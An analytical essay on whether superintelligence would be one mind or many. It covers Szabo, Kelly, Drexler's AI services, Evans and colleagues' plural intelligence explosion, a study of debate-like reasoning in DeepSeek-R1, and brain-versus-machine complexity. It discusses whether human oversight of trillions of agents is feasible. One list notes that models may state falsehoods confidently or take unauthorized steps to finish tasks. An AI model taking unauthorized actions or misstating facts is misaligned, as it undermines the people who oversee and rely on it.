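In a 2011 blog post and the discussion below it, Szabo pointed out that engineers had been putting human intelligence into machines bit by bit for centuries, first arithmetic, then accounting and typesetting. Each of these had its own period of very fast growth, but intelligence in general never did. At the start of the 20th century, mental arithmetic was one of the main signs of intelligence. Machines now do quadrillions of additions for each one a person does, and hardly anybody minds. Szabo expected the rest of human thought to go the same way, with people becoming obsolete one skill at a time rather than on any notable date.

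His economic reason was the division of labor. Modern economies are productive because firms and workers specialize, and he thought the same would apply to software. Even if somebody built a general machine, he expected specialized ones to beat it in every market it entered.

Szabo also had a mathematical reason. People who believed in general AI often cited AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal learner that can adapt to any environment a computer could simulate. No real computer can run AIXI. Hutter described a version with a time limit, but Szabo noted that the time it needs grows exponentially with the size of the environment, while programs built for a particular task are often exponentially faster.

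Suppose, for example, that the price of a house depends on 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether it has a garage. A learner with no assumptions about how features affect prices has to see every combination, or just over a billion houses (2³⁰). A learner built on the correct assumption that each feature adds a fixed amount needs only 31 well-chosen sales.

One commenter answered that a general machine would only have to earn more than it cost to run, even if specialized machines outperformed it. People are slow, general thinkers who understand almost nothing of what goes on inside their computers, and they succeed by trying specialized tools and keeping the ones that seem to work. The commenter asked why a general machine couldn't learn to do this as well as people, and then better.

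Szabo replied that people aren't general in that sense, because each of us is a collection of special-purpose learning techniques, some inherited and others picked up from parents, schools and jobs. This protects his claim about AIXI but weakens his forecast. If he is right, a company could build a machine with an equally large collection of techniques, and it would compete with people for the same work.

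### The forecast after 2020

Szabo's prediction that general machines would be hopelessly uncompetitive was wrong for most work done with words. Since about 2020, AI companies have trained large language models on text from nearly every field, and a single model can translate, summarize, answer legal questions and write programs. Many firms that would once have bought a separate program for each of these jobs now use one model for all of them. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, difficult mathematics and graduate-level science without retraining it for each.

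He was right about some other work. Dedicated programs still play chess far better than language models do, and biologists predict the shapes of proteins with systems built for the purpose. But a language model can run a chess program or a calculator when a task requires one, which is the arrangement the commenter described.

The mathematics is correct, but it applies to a learner that starts with no knowledge. A language model has already absorbed a lot of structure before anybody gives it a task, and much of that structure is useful in many fields. In the house example, it would start with a good idea that garages raise prices. Learning is fast when the learner knows about the task in advance, and the argument doesn't rule out one machine having this knowledge about thousands of tasks.

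Szabo's account of how people become obsolete has held up better than his account of the machines. Employers still automate work task by task, even when the same model does all the tasks. But he expected displaced workers to retrain, as they had since adding machines replaced mental arithmetic, and retraining now offers less protection. A bookkeeper who loses work to a general model and retrains as a translator will compete with the same model, and one new release can improve it at both jobs on the same day.

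### Intelligence without a single scale

The idea of a superintelligence far above us assumes that intelligence can be ranked on a scale. Kelly (2017) denied this in *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for *Wired*. He listed five assumptions behind the idea of a superhuman AI takeover, said that no evidence supported any of them, and offered a "heresy" in place of each.

| Assumption | Kelly's heresy |
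| --- | --- |
| AI is already getting smarter than us at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless |
| We will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like our own | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs won't be either |
| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit how well other materials can emulate human thinking |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | Every dimension of intelligence is finite |
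| An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

Kelly compared the usual picture of intelligence to the old ladder of nature, which put animals on the lower rungs and humans near the top. Biologists have dropped the ladder because every living species has been evolving for the same length of time. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly expected AI to produce many new kinds of mind that exceed us in some respects and fall short in others, and thought "no one entity will do all we do better". He noted that two centuries after the industrial revolution, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task.

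He is right that intelligence has no single scale, but one mind can still be better than another. Chess skill has many dimensions, including openings, tactics and endgames, and a grandmaster is better than a beginner in all of them. Beating people at everything is a much harder test. If a machine had a 95% chance of surpassing us on each of 100 independent dimensions, it would have only a 0.6% chance of surpassing us on all of them. But a machine could fail this test and still be very powerful, just as people control forests even though squirrels are better at remembering where they buried their acorns.

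Kelly also argued that engineers can't optimize everything at once, so a do-everything mind, like a Swiss Army knife, will be worse at each job than a specialist. This holds when both have the same budget. A phone made in 2026 takes better pictures than most cameras sold in 1990 and is also a better calculator and map, because decades of progress and enormous sales made all of these improvements possible together. Whether general AI beats specialized AI in the same way depends on how much money and computing power each receives, and general models have received a great deal of both.

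The rest of Kelly's list concerns speed and limits more than the number of machines. When he asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially, Kurzweil wrote back that AI advances by levels, and that each additional level takes exponentially more computing and complexity. Kelly took this as nearly the opposite of an explosion. He also mocked "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. Even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider, and experiments on living cells can't go faster than the cells do. These are good reasons to doubt that everything could change in a weekend, but the same limits would apply to many machines as much as to one.

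### Services instead of a mind

Drexler (2019), an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, objected to the usual picture of a superintelligence as a mind with goals that chooses actions to achieve them. This idealization began as a model of human decision-makers. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he proposed looking instead at how people make AI systems and what they use them for. Research and development produces the systems, and the systems perform tasks, which he called providing services.

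His slides for a workshop in January 2019, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, take the argument further. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so engineers can automate it one task at a time. Automated research then improves the technology that does the research. Eventually AI services can do every task that people do, and others besides, including developing new services. Drexler held that the ability to develop new services already amounts to general intelligence. If a hospital needed a program to read a rare kind of scan, for example, one service could collect the scans, another could train the program and a third could test it. No single service would need to understand medicine, engineering and hospital budgets at once.

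*Book Review Reframing Superintelligence* illustrates the idea with a superintelligent version of Google Translate. It might translate between hundreds of languages and handle puns that span several of them, but it would still be a translation app, with no desire to take over the world or even to get better at translating.

Drexler's services can still improve one another, so he kept Good's feedback loop without the single machine at its center. Shah (2019), in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes the result as an intelligence explosion that surpasses human abilities before any single general agent exists. Drexler therefore criticizes the idea of a lone superintelligence but accepts that growth could be very rapid.

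The model also leaves room for agents, the kind of machine that worries people. Drexler treated them as "a class of service-providing products", as quoted in the reference entry *Comprehensive AI Services*. Nobody would need to build an agent to make progress, but customers might want one anyway. A company would pay a lot for a machine it could tell to make money, with no further instructions. By 2026, AI companies were selling agents that work toward a goal for hours at a time.

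Four years later, Drexler thought his model still fitted the industry quite well, although language models had turned out very different from anything he had expected. A chatbot that waits for a request and answers it is a service in his sense. But his model fits less well than it seems to, because a translation service, a tutoring service and a coding service may now all be the same language model with different instructions, and the same company may own all three.

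### Intelligence as something groups have

The most recent case against a single superintelligence is *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science* by Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026). They call the idea of one mind improving itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They still expect an intelligence explosion, but a plural and social one, in which intelligence grows the way a city does.

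Part of their argument is that there have been several earlier intelligence explosions, and that each came from a new way of thinking together, without any upgrade to individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups got larger. Language allowed each generation to build on what earlier ones had learned. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored that knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand what they did for the economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than he was. On this view, language models continue the series because they learn from the written record of human social life.

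Writing and law spread far too quickly for brains to have changed, which supports the view that those gains in intelligence came from social organization. The history is less convincing for earlier steps. Human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, and chimpanzees could not keep grain accounts however well they were organized. If living in larger groups favored larger brains, then individual and social intelligence rose together, and the record doesn't show that either is possible without the other.

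Evans and colleagues also rely on experimental evidence from the study of DeepSeek-R1 by Kim and his co-authors, who include Evans and Agüera y Arcas. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. The researchers found that this working often reads like a conversation in which different voices seem to propose ideas, object to them and settle the disagreement. They call this a "society of thought".

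They gave 8,262 problems to two reasoning models, R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the working and counted four kinds of conversational behavior: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, conflict between perspectives, and reconciliation. Repeated question-and-answer was about 35 percentage points more common in R1's working than in DeepSeek-V3's, an ordinary model built on the same base, and perspective shifts were 21 points more common. Both comparisons use the same problems and adjust for length, so the differences don't simply reflect R1 writing more.

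That shows a correlation, so Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment. They searched the internal activity of a smaller model, an 8-billion-parameter one trained to imitate R1, for patterns linked to conversation. They picked one that is active on words such as "Oh!" and strengthened it while the model played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy over 1,024 problems rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and all four conversational behaviors became more frequent.

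In a third experiment, the researchers trained models with 3 billion parameters on the same game, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. One model went from almost no correct answers to about 58%, and it began to question and argue with itself, though nobody had rewarded this. Before training, some models were also given a few hundred worked solutions to copy, written either as dialogues or as monologues. After 40 steps of training, the models that had copied dialogues got about 38% right, and those that had copied monologues got 28%. In a second family of models, the scores after 150 steps were 40% and 18%.

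### How much the inner debates show

The experiments give good evidence that something in this conversational style helps small models with arithmetic puzzles, but weaker evidence that several perspectives are responsible. The pattern behind "Oh!" marks surprise, which might help just by making the model check its work, and strengthening the pattern did lead to much more checking. The study's statistical analysis attributed a little over a fifth of the gain to checking, backtracking and similar habits, and the rest to a direct effect, which only means that those habits didn't account for it. Suppressing the same pattern reduced all four conversational behaviors but lowered accuracy by only about three points, to 23.8%. Strengthening other conversational patterns at random gave accuracy only about four points higher than strengthening random patterns unrelated to conversation.

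Counting the voices is also difficult. To test Gemini on this, the researchers gave it transcripts of 1,196 public debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates followed the true number of speakers closely, and it assigned 82% of the words to the right person when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test doesn't show how many voices Gemini would count in one person thinking aloud, who also says "wait, that can't be right" and tries something else.

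Some evidence suggests that reasoning doesn't reliably widen a model's range of ideas. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compared stories written with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning made one model family's stories more alike and another's less alike, and the overall difference was small. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that a model's written reasoning sometimes doesn't match its final answer, about as often when the reasoning is short as when it is long. It also cites other research in which later parts of the reasoning had less and less effect on the answer.

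Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the models' written reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. The *Science* essay makes a stronger claim, that an intelligence explosion has already begun and is taking place partly in the debates "inside every reasoning model", although the study examined the reasoning of two such models and some smaller relatives.

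Even if the strongest reading is correct and reasoning really is a debate among different perspectives, R1 is still a single model, which one company trained and anyone can run as one program. If it can produce the whole debate by itself, then one machine can have the benefits of a group. A superintelligence might therefore be a society on the inside, as Vinge and Minsky thought, but the finding wouldn't show that there must be more than one superintelligence.

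### Do people stay in the loop?

Evans and colleagues write that "humans remain in the loop" and describe institutions in which people and AI agents fill different roles. They expect eight billion people to interact with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions. They support the claim about people with the precedent of earlier transitions, the current popularity of human-AI teams, and an argument that power should check power, but they offer no data for it.

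The Sumerian scribe is not a very comforting precedent, because by their own account he was in the loop but didn't understand what the system was doing. Their comparison with courts suggests that machines could replace people. A court works, they say, because "judge" and "attorney" are well-defined roles that don't depend on who fills them. They want AI institutions to be designed the same way, so that a participant's identity matters less than whether it can do the job. Only a rule would then stop a machine from taking over a person's role.

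Human oversight would also be difficult at this scale. With a trillion agents and eight billion people, there would be 125 agents for each person. If every agent made 100 decisions a day and everyone, including young children, spent eight hours a day checking them, each decision would get about 2.3 seconds. People could check a sample, or set general rules and leave the rest alone, and this might be enough to keep real control. But it would take careful design, which the essay presents more as a recommendation than a prediction.

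The argument that no single intelligence should regulate itself is a good reason to want people involved in regulation, but it doesn't show that they will be. Competition among many machines could give people some protection, since they could switch suppliers or play one owner off against another, but it also pushes firms to stop waiting for human approval.

### A superintelligence made of many machines

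Having many machines doesn't rule out a superintelligence either. Bostrom described three forms of it, and two of them, a faster mind and a better one, match Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity. The third is collective superintelligence. Following his book, the reference entry *Collective superintelligence* defines it as a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system in many very general areas. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, such a system is especially good at problems it can split into parts and work on in parallel.

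Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence requires a group that far outperforms today's best groups, including companies and whole scientific communities. If a group only had to outperform one person, collective superintelligence would have existed for centuries, because the members of a large university together know more than any professor in it. Drexler's services could meet Bostrom's definition, and so could the city of minds that Evans and his co-authors describe. Someone who accepts everything in their essay can therefore still expect a superintelligence and worry about what it would do.

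Whether a group behaves like many agents or like one depends partly on how different its members are. Suppose 101 advisers each give the right answer 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right more than 99.99% of the time. If they are all copies that make the same mistakes, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser.

Copies of today's models can be very alike. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 judged how likely various conclusions were, thirty times for each question, and its answers hardly varied. It mostly replied without written reasoning, which may have made the answers more uniform. In the same research, telling models to answer as different people produced less variety than real people show. Personas worked better for brainstorming. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in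 Large Language Models* (2026), they brought the variety of GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas most of the way to the human level, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's matched it.

Agents that talk to one another may also come to rely on the same information. *Mind or Message?* (2026) describes a simulation in which pairs of agents talked and then answered questions about each other. When asked what its partner believed about it, an agent matched the partner's stated belief 72.5% of the time, but the partner's belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Most likely, both agents took their answers from the shared transcript without forming an independent view of what the other privately wanted. People do this too, but they usually bring more of their own history to a conversation.

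None of this proves that copies would act as a unit. Two copies with opposing instructions can work against each other. But an owner can give a million copies the same instructions, and can retrain or switch off all of them together. No employer has had that much control over a million people, because people misunderstand orders, leak documents and resign. Evans and colleagues note that agents can already split into copies, share out a task and recombine the results, and they present this as a sign of plurality. But if one company owns every copy and collects every result, the copies can also be fairly described as a single very large worker.

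This matters for their main proposal, that AI systems should check one another as branches of government do. In one of their examples, a labor department's AI audits a company's hiring program for bias. If both are copies of the same model, the auditor may well miss the same things. For an independent check, the department would have to get its model from a different laboratory, and another laboratory would need to have one that was good enough.

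## Whether any machine must match the complexity of a human being

People who expect many machines instead of one mind often add that no single machine is as complex as a human being. Some find this comforting, reasoning that a simpler thing can't outdo a more complex one, or that the world will still need people for whatever the machines lack. Others accept the claim but expect people to become less relevant anyway, because no single machine has to match a person for that to happen.

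Whether the claim is true depends on how one measures complexity. One can count a thing's parts, find the length of its shortest complete description, measure its computing power, or look at the range of things it can do. The figures below are rough, and some could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

| Measure | A person | A machine in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of parts | 86 billion neurons, with at least 100 trillion connections | 208 billion transistors on one AI chip; a trillion or more parameters in a large model |
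| Shortest description | Under 100 million bytes for the genome; perhaps 450 trillion for the wiring of a grown brain | A few million bytes for a training program; one or two trillion for a trained model |
| Computing power, in operations per second | Probably 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁵ for one chip; about 10²¹ for the largest clusters |
| Range of abilities | Nearly everything daily life requires, and a few specialties | Most kinds of expert work with text and code, and very little physical work |

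### Counting parts

Nvidia's B200, a chip used in many AI data centers, has more transistors than a brain has neurons. But a transistor is only a switch, while a large neuron receives thousands of inputs, so it is fairer to count the brain's connections. There are about 500 times as many of these as there are transistors on the chip. There are also about 100 times as many as there are parameters in a trillion-parameter language model. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and many of them set how strongly one unit in the network affects another.)

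A data center with 450,000 of these chips has hundreds of times as many transistors as a human brain has connections. Whether it counts as a single machine depends partly on how "machine" is defined, but one company owns it and one program can run across all of it.

Part counts don't say much about ability in any case. A beach has more grains of sand than a brain has neurons.

### The shortest description

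A better measure of complexity is the length of the shortest instructions that would reproduce a thing exactly, because it does not count repetition. For a person, this length differs greatly depending on whether the instructions describe the genome or the grown brain.

In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil put the human genome at 800 million bytes, or 23 million after removing repeated sequences. He has also given the reduced size as 50 million bytes, and as a range of 30 to 100 million. He estimated that a description of the brain's connections alone would be a million times longer than the genome. A rough calculation supports this estimate. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so listing where each of 100 trillion connections leads takes about 450 trillion bytes, a little over half a million times the size of the uncompressed genome.

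The genome can produce something so much larger because, according to Kurzweil, it specifies processes that start from random wiring and then organize themselves, instead of listing the connections.

Much of the information in a full description of a grown brain may therefore be unimportant. Describing the exact order of a shuffled pack of cards takes about 226 bits, but any shuffled order will do for a game, and the instruction "shuffle the cards" is enough to produce one. Identical twins' brains are wired differently, and both work. A complete description of one person's brain must be very long, but a description of some brain that works equally well might be much shorter.

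Language models also have a short version and a long one. The program that trains a model might take up a few million bytes, while the trained model takes up a trillion or more, most of it learned from text. Comparing the two long versions, the grown brain is a few hundred times as complex as the trained model, though an unknown part of that difference is random detail. Comparing the short version of one with the long version of the other is misleading. The trained model looks about 20,000 times as complex as the human genome, and the grown brain looks about a hundred million times as complex as the training program.

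### Computing power

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to estimate the brain's computing power. Carlsmith, a philosopher, consulted more than thirty experts for the grant-making organization then called Open Philanthropy. He asked how many arithmetical operations per second would be enough for a computer with the right software to perform the brain's tasks equally well.

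Carlsmith's main estimate comes from counting signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections, and each carries a signal once every one to ten seconds on average. A computer might need 1 to 100 operations to work out the effect of each signal. Multiplying the low figures gives 10¹³ operations per second, and the high figures give 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough.

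Carlsmith used physics to set an upper limit on the brain's computation. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature uses at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, that is also the most operations the brain can do per second. Carlsmith didn't consider this argument conclusive, but he put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ operations per second to match the brain at less than 10%.

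In 2020 a $10,000 chip could do about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could do 4 × 10¹⁷, so a single machine already exceeded Carlsmith's main range. In 2026 one B200 chip exceeds his middle estimate, and 450,000 of them together reach 10²¹ operations per second.

Vinge reported a much more pessimistic view from a workshop that the computer maker Thinking Machines held in 1992. Most participants expected computers to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons did far more computing than people believed, so computers might be ten billion times too weak. The following year, the company's CM-5 topped the first list of the world's fastest supercomputers, at about 6 × 10¹⁰ operations per second. Ten billion times that is 6 × 10²⁰ operations per second, about the speed of 270,000 B200s. The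 largest AI data centers now have that much computing power, so even the pessimists' requirement has been met, though the CM-5's operations were more precise than those that AI chips do at this speed.

Performing enough operations doesn't by itself make a computer as capable as a brain. Carlsmith described a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its connections. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) identifies memory and the links between chips as still the main hardware limits on large simulations.

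Training also takes far more computing than running the finished system, so a computer that can run a mind may be much too slow to train one. In Carlsmith's example, a program that recognizes images needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train.

### How complicated is one neuron?

The minority at the 1992 workshop were partly right about neurons. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tested how large an artificial network has to be to copy one neuron. They trained networks to predict, to the millisecond, when a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex would fire.

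A network with a single hidden unit could copy a simple textbook neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. Copying the detailed neuron took a network with seven layers and 128 channels in each. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, which make the effect of one input depend on neighboring inputs, so the inputs don't simply add up. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron* (2021) gave the published result as five to eight layers. Human neurons appear harder still to copy. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, networks of every depth tested copied a human neuron less accurately than the corresponding rat neuron.

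Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021) suggested treating many of the brain's neurons as deep networks. The seven-layer network used to model a single neuron had about 10 million parameters, so 86 billion copies would have almost 10¹⁸, or 860,000 times as many as a trillion-parameter model.

Two years later, *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) described a network that copied the same simulated neuron equally well with about 8,000 parameters. The earlier network had to compute the neuron's state from a long stretch of past inputs, while this one had a set of internal memories that fade at different speeds, as quantities inside a real cell do. At this size, the 86 billion copies would have about 7 × 10¹⁴ parameters in total, or 700 times as many as the language model. Even this estimate is probably too high, because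 most of the brain's neurons are much smaller than the simulated one.

Both experiments used the same neuron, but the estimate of its complexity fell more than a thousandfold because somebody found a better way to describe it. Nobody knows whether 8,000 parameters is the minimum. *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons* (2026) builds networks from such neurons and divides a fixed number of parameters among them. A million parameters could make 1,000 neurons with 1,000 each or 100 neurons with 10,000 each, which is another reason not to rely much on the number of parts.

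These experiments also don't show that thinking depends on everything a neuron does. In a passage reprinted in *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)*, Kurzweil agreed with critics that neurons are far more complicated than the units in artificial networks, but said that what a region of the brain does is often simpler than the neurons in it.

### Mapping a cubic millimeter

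In 1979 Francis Crick, one of the discoverers of the structure of DNA, said it was no use asking for the impossible, such as the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimeter of brain and the firing of all its neurons. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, came close. They recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse while it watched videos, then cut that piece of brain into nearly 28,000 slices and imaged them with five electron microscopes over six months. The reconstruction has more than 200,000 cells and half a billion connections, though people have proofread only some of the neurons.

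A human brain is more than a million times larger. The same five microscopes would need over 600,000 years to image one, and the images would fill about 2.5 billion terabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost of reconstructing a neuron at around $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, down from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm. At that price, reconstructing all the neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and probably more because human neurons are bigger.

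These numbers reflect how hard it is to image a brain rather than how complex the brain is. The mouse images take up about 4 million bytes per connection, but recording which two cells a connection joins takes only a few bytes.

The map also leaves out things that may be essential. Zanichelli and colleagues say it is still unknown which biological details a faithful copy needs, and the candidates include hormones, individual proteins and the brain's non-neuronal cells. Nobody has yet recorded every spike of nearly every neuron in any animal's brain, even in a worm with 302 neurons.

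But only some purposes require a copy of this kind. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of behavior, from a simulation, which only has to match the behavior. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could write convincingly in the diarist's style, but it would probably make something up if you asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. Someone who hopes to live on inside a computer needs an emulation, but a simulation is enough for an employer who wants letters in the diarist's style.

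### The complexity brake and the size of the genome

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011 that the brain's complexity would delay the singularity well past 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. In their view, people can get that software only by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They argued that understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would require science to speed up enormously.

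Allen and Greaves thought science was more likely to slow down. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they said that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps turning up more variation. They called this the complexity brake. They also doubted that a wiring diagram of the brain would solve the problem, since a complete anatomical drawing of a bird doesn't explain how it flies.

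In *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), Kurzweil began by complaining that Allen didn't seem to have read his book. His main argument was that the genome is too small to hold a separate design for every circuit in the brain. Those designs would take up hundreds of trillions of bytes, and the genome has only about 50 million. He concluded that most of the brain must consist of a few patterns repeated many times with random variation. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, he had earlier put the difference between the brain's design and the grown brain at a factor of about a billion.

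Kurzweil had made the same argument in a quarrel with the biologist PZ Myers, who thought he proposed working out the brain from its genes. *Kurzweil responds to PZ Myers* (2010) quotes his denial. He said he was only answering people who say that an artificial brain would require trillions of lines of code. A writer at Science 2.0 objected that a sequence isn't unimportant just because it appears in several places. But Kurzweil's compression doesn't discard the repeats, and even the uncompressed genome is only 800 million bytes.

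A more serious problem is that the genome is a short description only if a living cell is already there to interpret it. A cake recipe can be short because the cook knows what "fold in the flour" means and the recipe doesn't have to explain the chemistry of baking. An engineer who wanted to run the genome as a program would also have to write code for the chemistry.

A short description can also be very hard to find. A random password of twenty characters takes up twenty bytes, and nobody can guess it. Kurzweil expected people to understand the brain's basic principles by 2030. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, rightly complained that Kurzweil had given no reason for the date beyond a "vague mantra" about exponential growth. The size of the genome limits how complicated the design can be, but it can't be used to predict when anybody will work the design out.

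AI companies avoided the complexity brake without settling the argument about it. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, answered that people can model things they don't understand. He was thinking of brain scans, but his point also applies to language models, which engineers built without a detailed theory of the brain and whose inner workings they still understand poorly. Language models took the third of Allen and Greaves's routes, creating something from scratch. The brake does seem to apply to neuroscience, where 2045 still looks early for a complete account of the human brain.

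The same method works on parts of the brain. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, researchers trained an artificial network on the recordings from the mapped mouse, and it learned to predict how the neurons respond to videos without needing a theory of how they produce those responses.

### Von Neumann's threshold

In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann pointed out that living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves and, over long periods, more complicated. He saw this as an exception to the apparent rule that a machine can only build things simpler than itself. The rule seems plausible because a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a builder seems to need both a full plan of the product and the equipment to carry it out.

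He then described how a machine could do the same:

1. Machine A builds whatever a set of written instructions describes.
2. Machine B copies instructions without carrying them out.
3. Machine C controls the other two. It has A build the thing described, has B copy the instructions, and puts the copy inside the new thing.
4. Give the combination A + B + C a description of A + B + C, and it builds a copy of itself that contains its own instructions and can repeat the process.
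5. Add to the description some further machine, D. The offspring is then A + B + C + D, which is more complicated than its parent and can also reproduce.

The machine uses its instructions twice, once as orders to carry out and once as text to copy. The instructions therefore don't have to contain a description of themselves, which would lead to an endless regress. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in the same two ways.

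Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can only build things simpler than themselves, while machines above it can build things that are equally complex or more so. He admitted that he had no exact definition of complexity, but he meant something close to the ability to do complicated things.

A machine can be far less complex than a person and still help make something more complex than itself. Some bacteria reproduce with a genome of about 600,000 letters, or 150,000 bytes. So the first few steps of an intelligence explosion wouldn't have to start from a machine as complex as a person.

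But the argument leaves open who writes the description of D. Evolution produced its improvements through random copying errors and billions of years of selection, while Good's machine has to design them. If complexity is measured by the length of the shortest description, a program that runs without outside input can't produce anything much more complex than itself, because the program is already a description of its output. Any extra complexity has to come from outside the program, for example from chance, experience or data.

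Ability isn't limited in this way. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules and about 5 million games against itself, and became far stronger than any human player. The rules of Go fit on a page. A description of the trained player need be hardly longer than the rules, the learning program and a record of the random choices made in training, yet the trained player is far better at Go than the program was at the start.

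### What the best models can and can't do

Range of abilities is closest to what people usually mean when they say no machine is as complex as a person. It is also the hardest to quantify, since making tea, for example, could count as one ability or twenty.

A single general model in 2026 can solve research-level mathematics problems, write and test long programs, translate between dozens of languages, and answer difficult questions about law and medicine. No person has ever had that range of expert knowledge, so the best models already have broader professional skills than any one person.

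Machines are less versatile than people at everyday tasks. An ordinary adult can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen, find the cups and notice that the milk has gone off while calming a crying child. Robots can do parts of this in prepared conditions, but no robot can reliably do all of it.

The models also have gaps in work that needs no body:

- A model usually doesn't learn from a day's work as a new employee does. Unless somebody saves a note or retrains it, it can repeat next week a mistake that its user corrected today.
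- It is much better at problems with a checkable answer than at deciding which problem is worth solving. In open-ended research it can do competent engineering and still reach conclusions that specialists reject.
- It may state something false with complete confidence, or take a step that nobody authorized because the step helps to finish the task.
- It can misjudge the people or machines it deals with, as the agents in *Mind or Message?* did.

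Some of these gaps may close soon, as earlier ones did. Vinge gave a general reason to expect this when he replied to the physicist Roger Penrose, who had suggested that neurons use quantum effects that ordinary computers can't reproduce. According to *Excerpts from The Spike*, from a book by Damien Broderick, Vinge answered that if neurons have a special trick, engineers can learn it too, though it might take them extra decades. His answer applies to any ability that depends on a physical mechanism, but it includes no estimate of how many decades engineers would need.

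So the claim is false for computing power, at least if Carlsmith's estimate is roughly right. For the number of parts, it depends on whether a data center counts as one machine. The claim is probably true for the length of a full description of an adult brain, and it is true for range of abilities if that includes everyday physical tasks.

### Less complex, so less capable?

Even where the claim is true, a machine isn't necessarily less capable than a person at a particular task. A pocket calculator is simpler than a person by every measure in the table, but it is better at long division. Most tasks require only a small part of a person's complexity. A machine that drafts contracts doesn't need an immune system, and it doesn't need to coordinate movement, which is the best-known function of the cerebellum, where about four-fifths of the brain's neurons are.

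Allen and Greaves's bird example also applies here. A sparrow heals its own wings, finds its own food and reproduces, none of which an airliner can do. The airliner can carry 300 people across an ocean because its designers needed only lift and thrust, and left out a bird's other abilities.

The inference works better when a task draws on most of a person's abilities. Looking after a relative with dementia takes lifting, cooking, patience, and enough years with her to know what she means when she uses the wrong word. A machine that did all of this well would need a range of abilities close to a human carer's, although it wouldn't need 100 trillion connections arranged like those in the carer's brain.

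### Less complex, so people stay needed?

Employers can use several specialized machines together, so that one does what another cannot, and Szabo's machines would displace people in this way. A person would have to supply what a machine lacks only if that machine were used alone.

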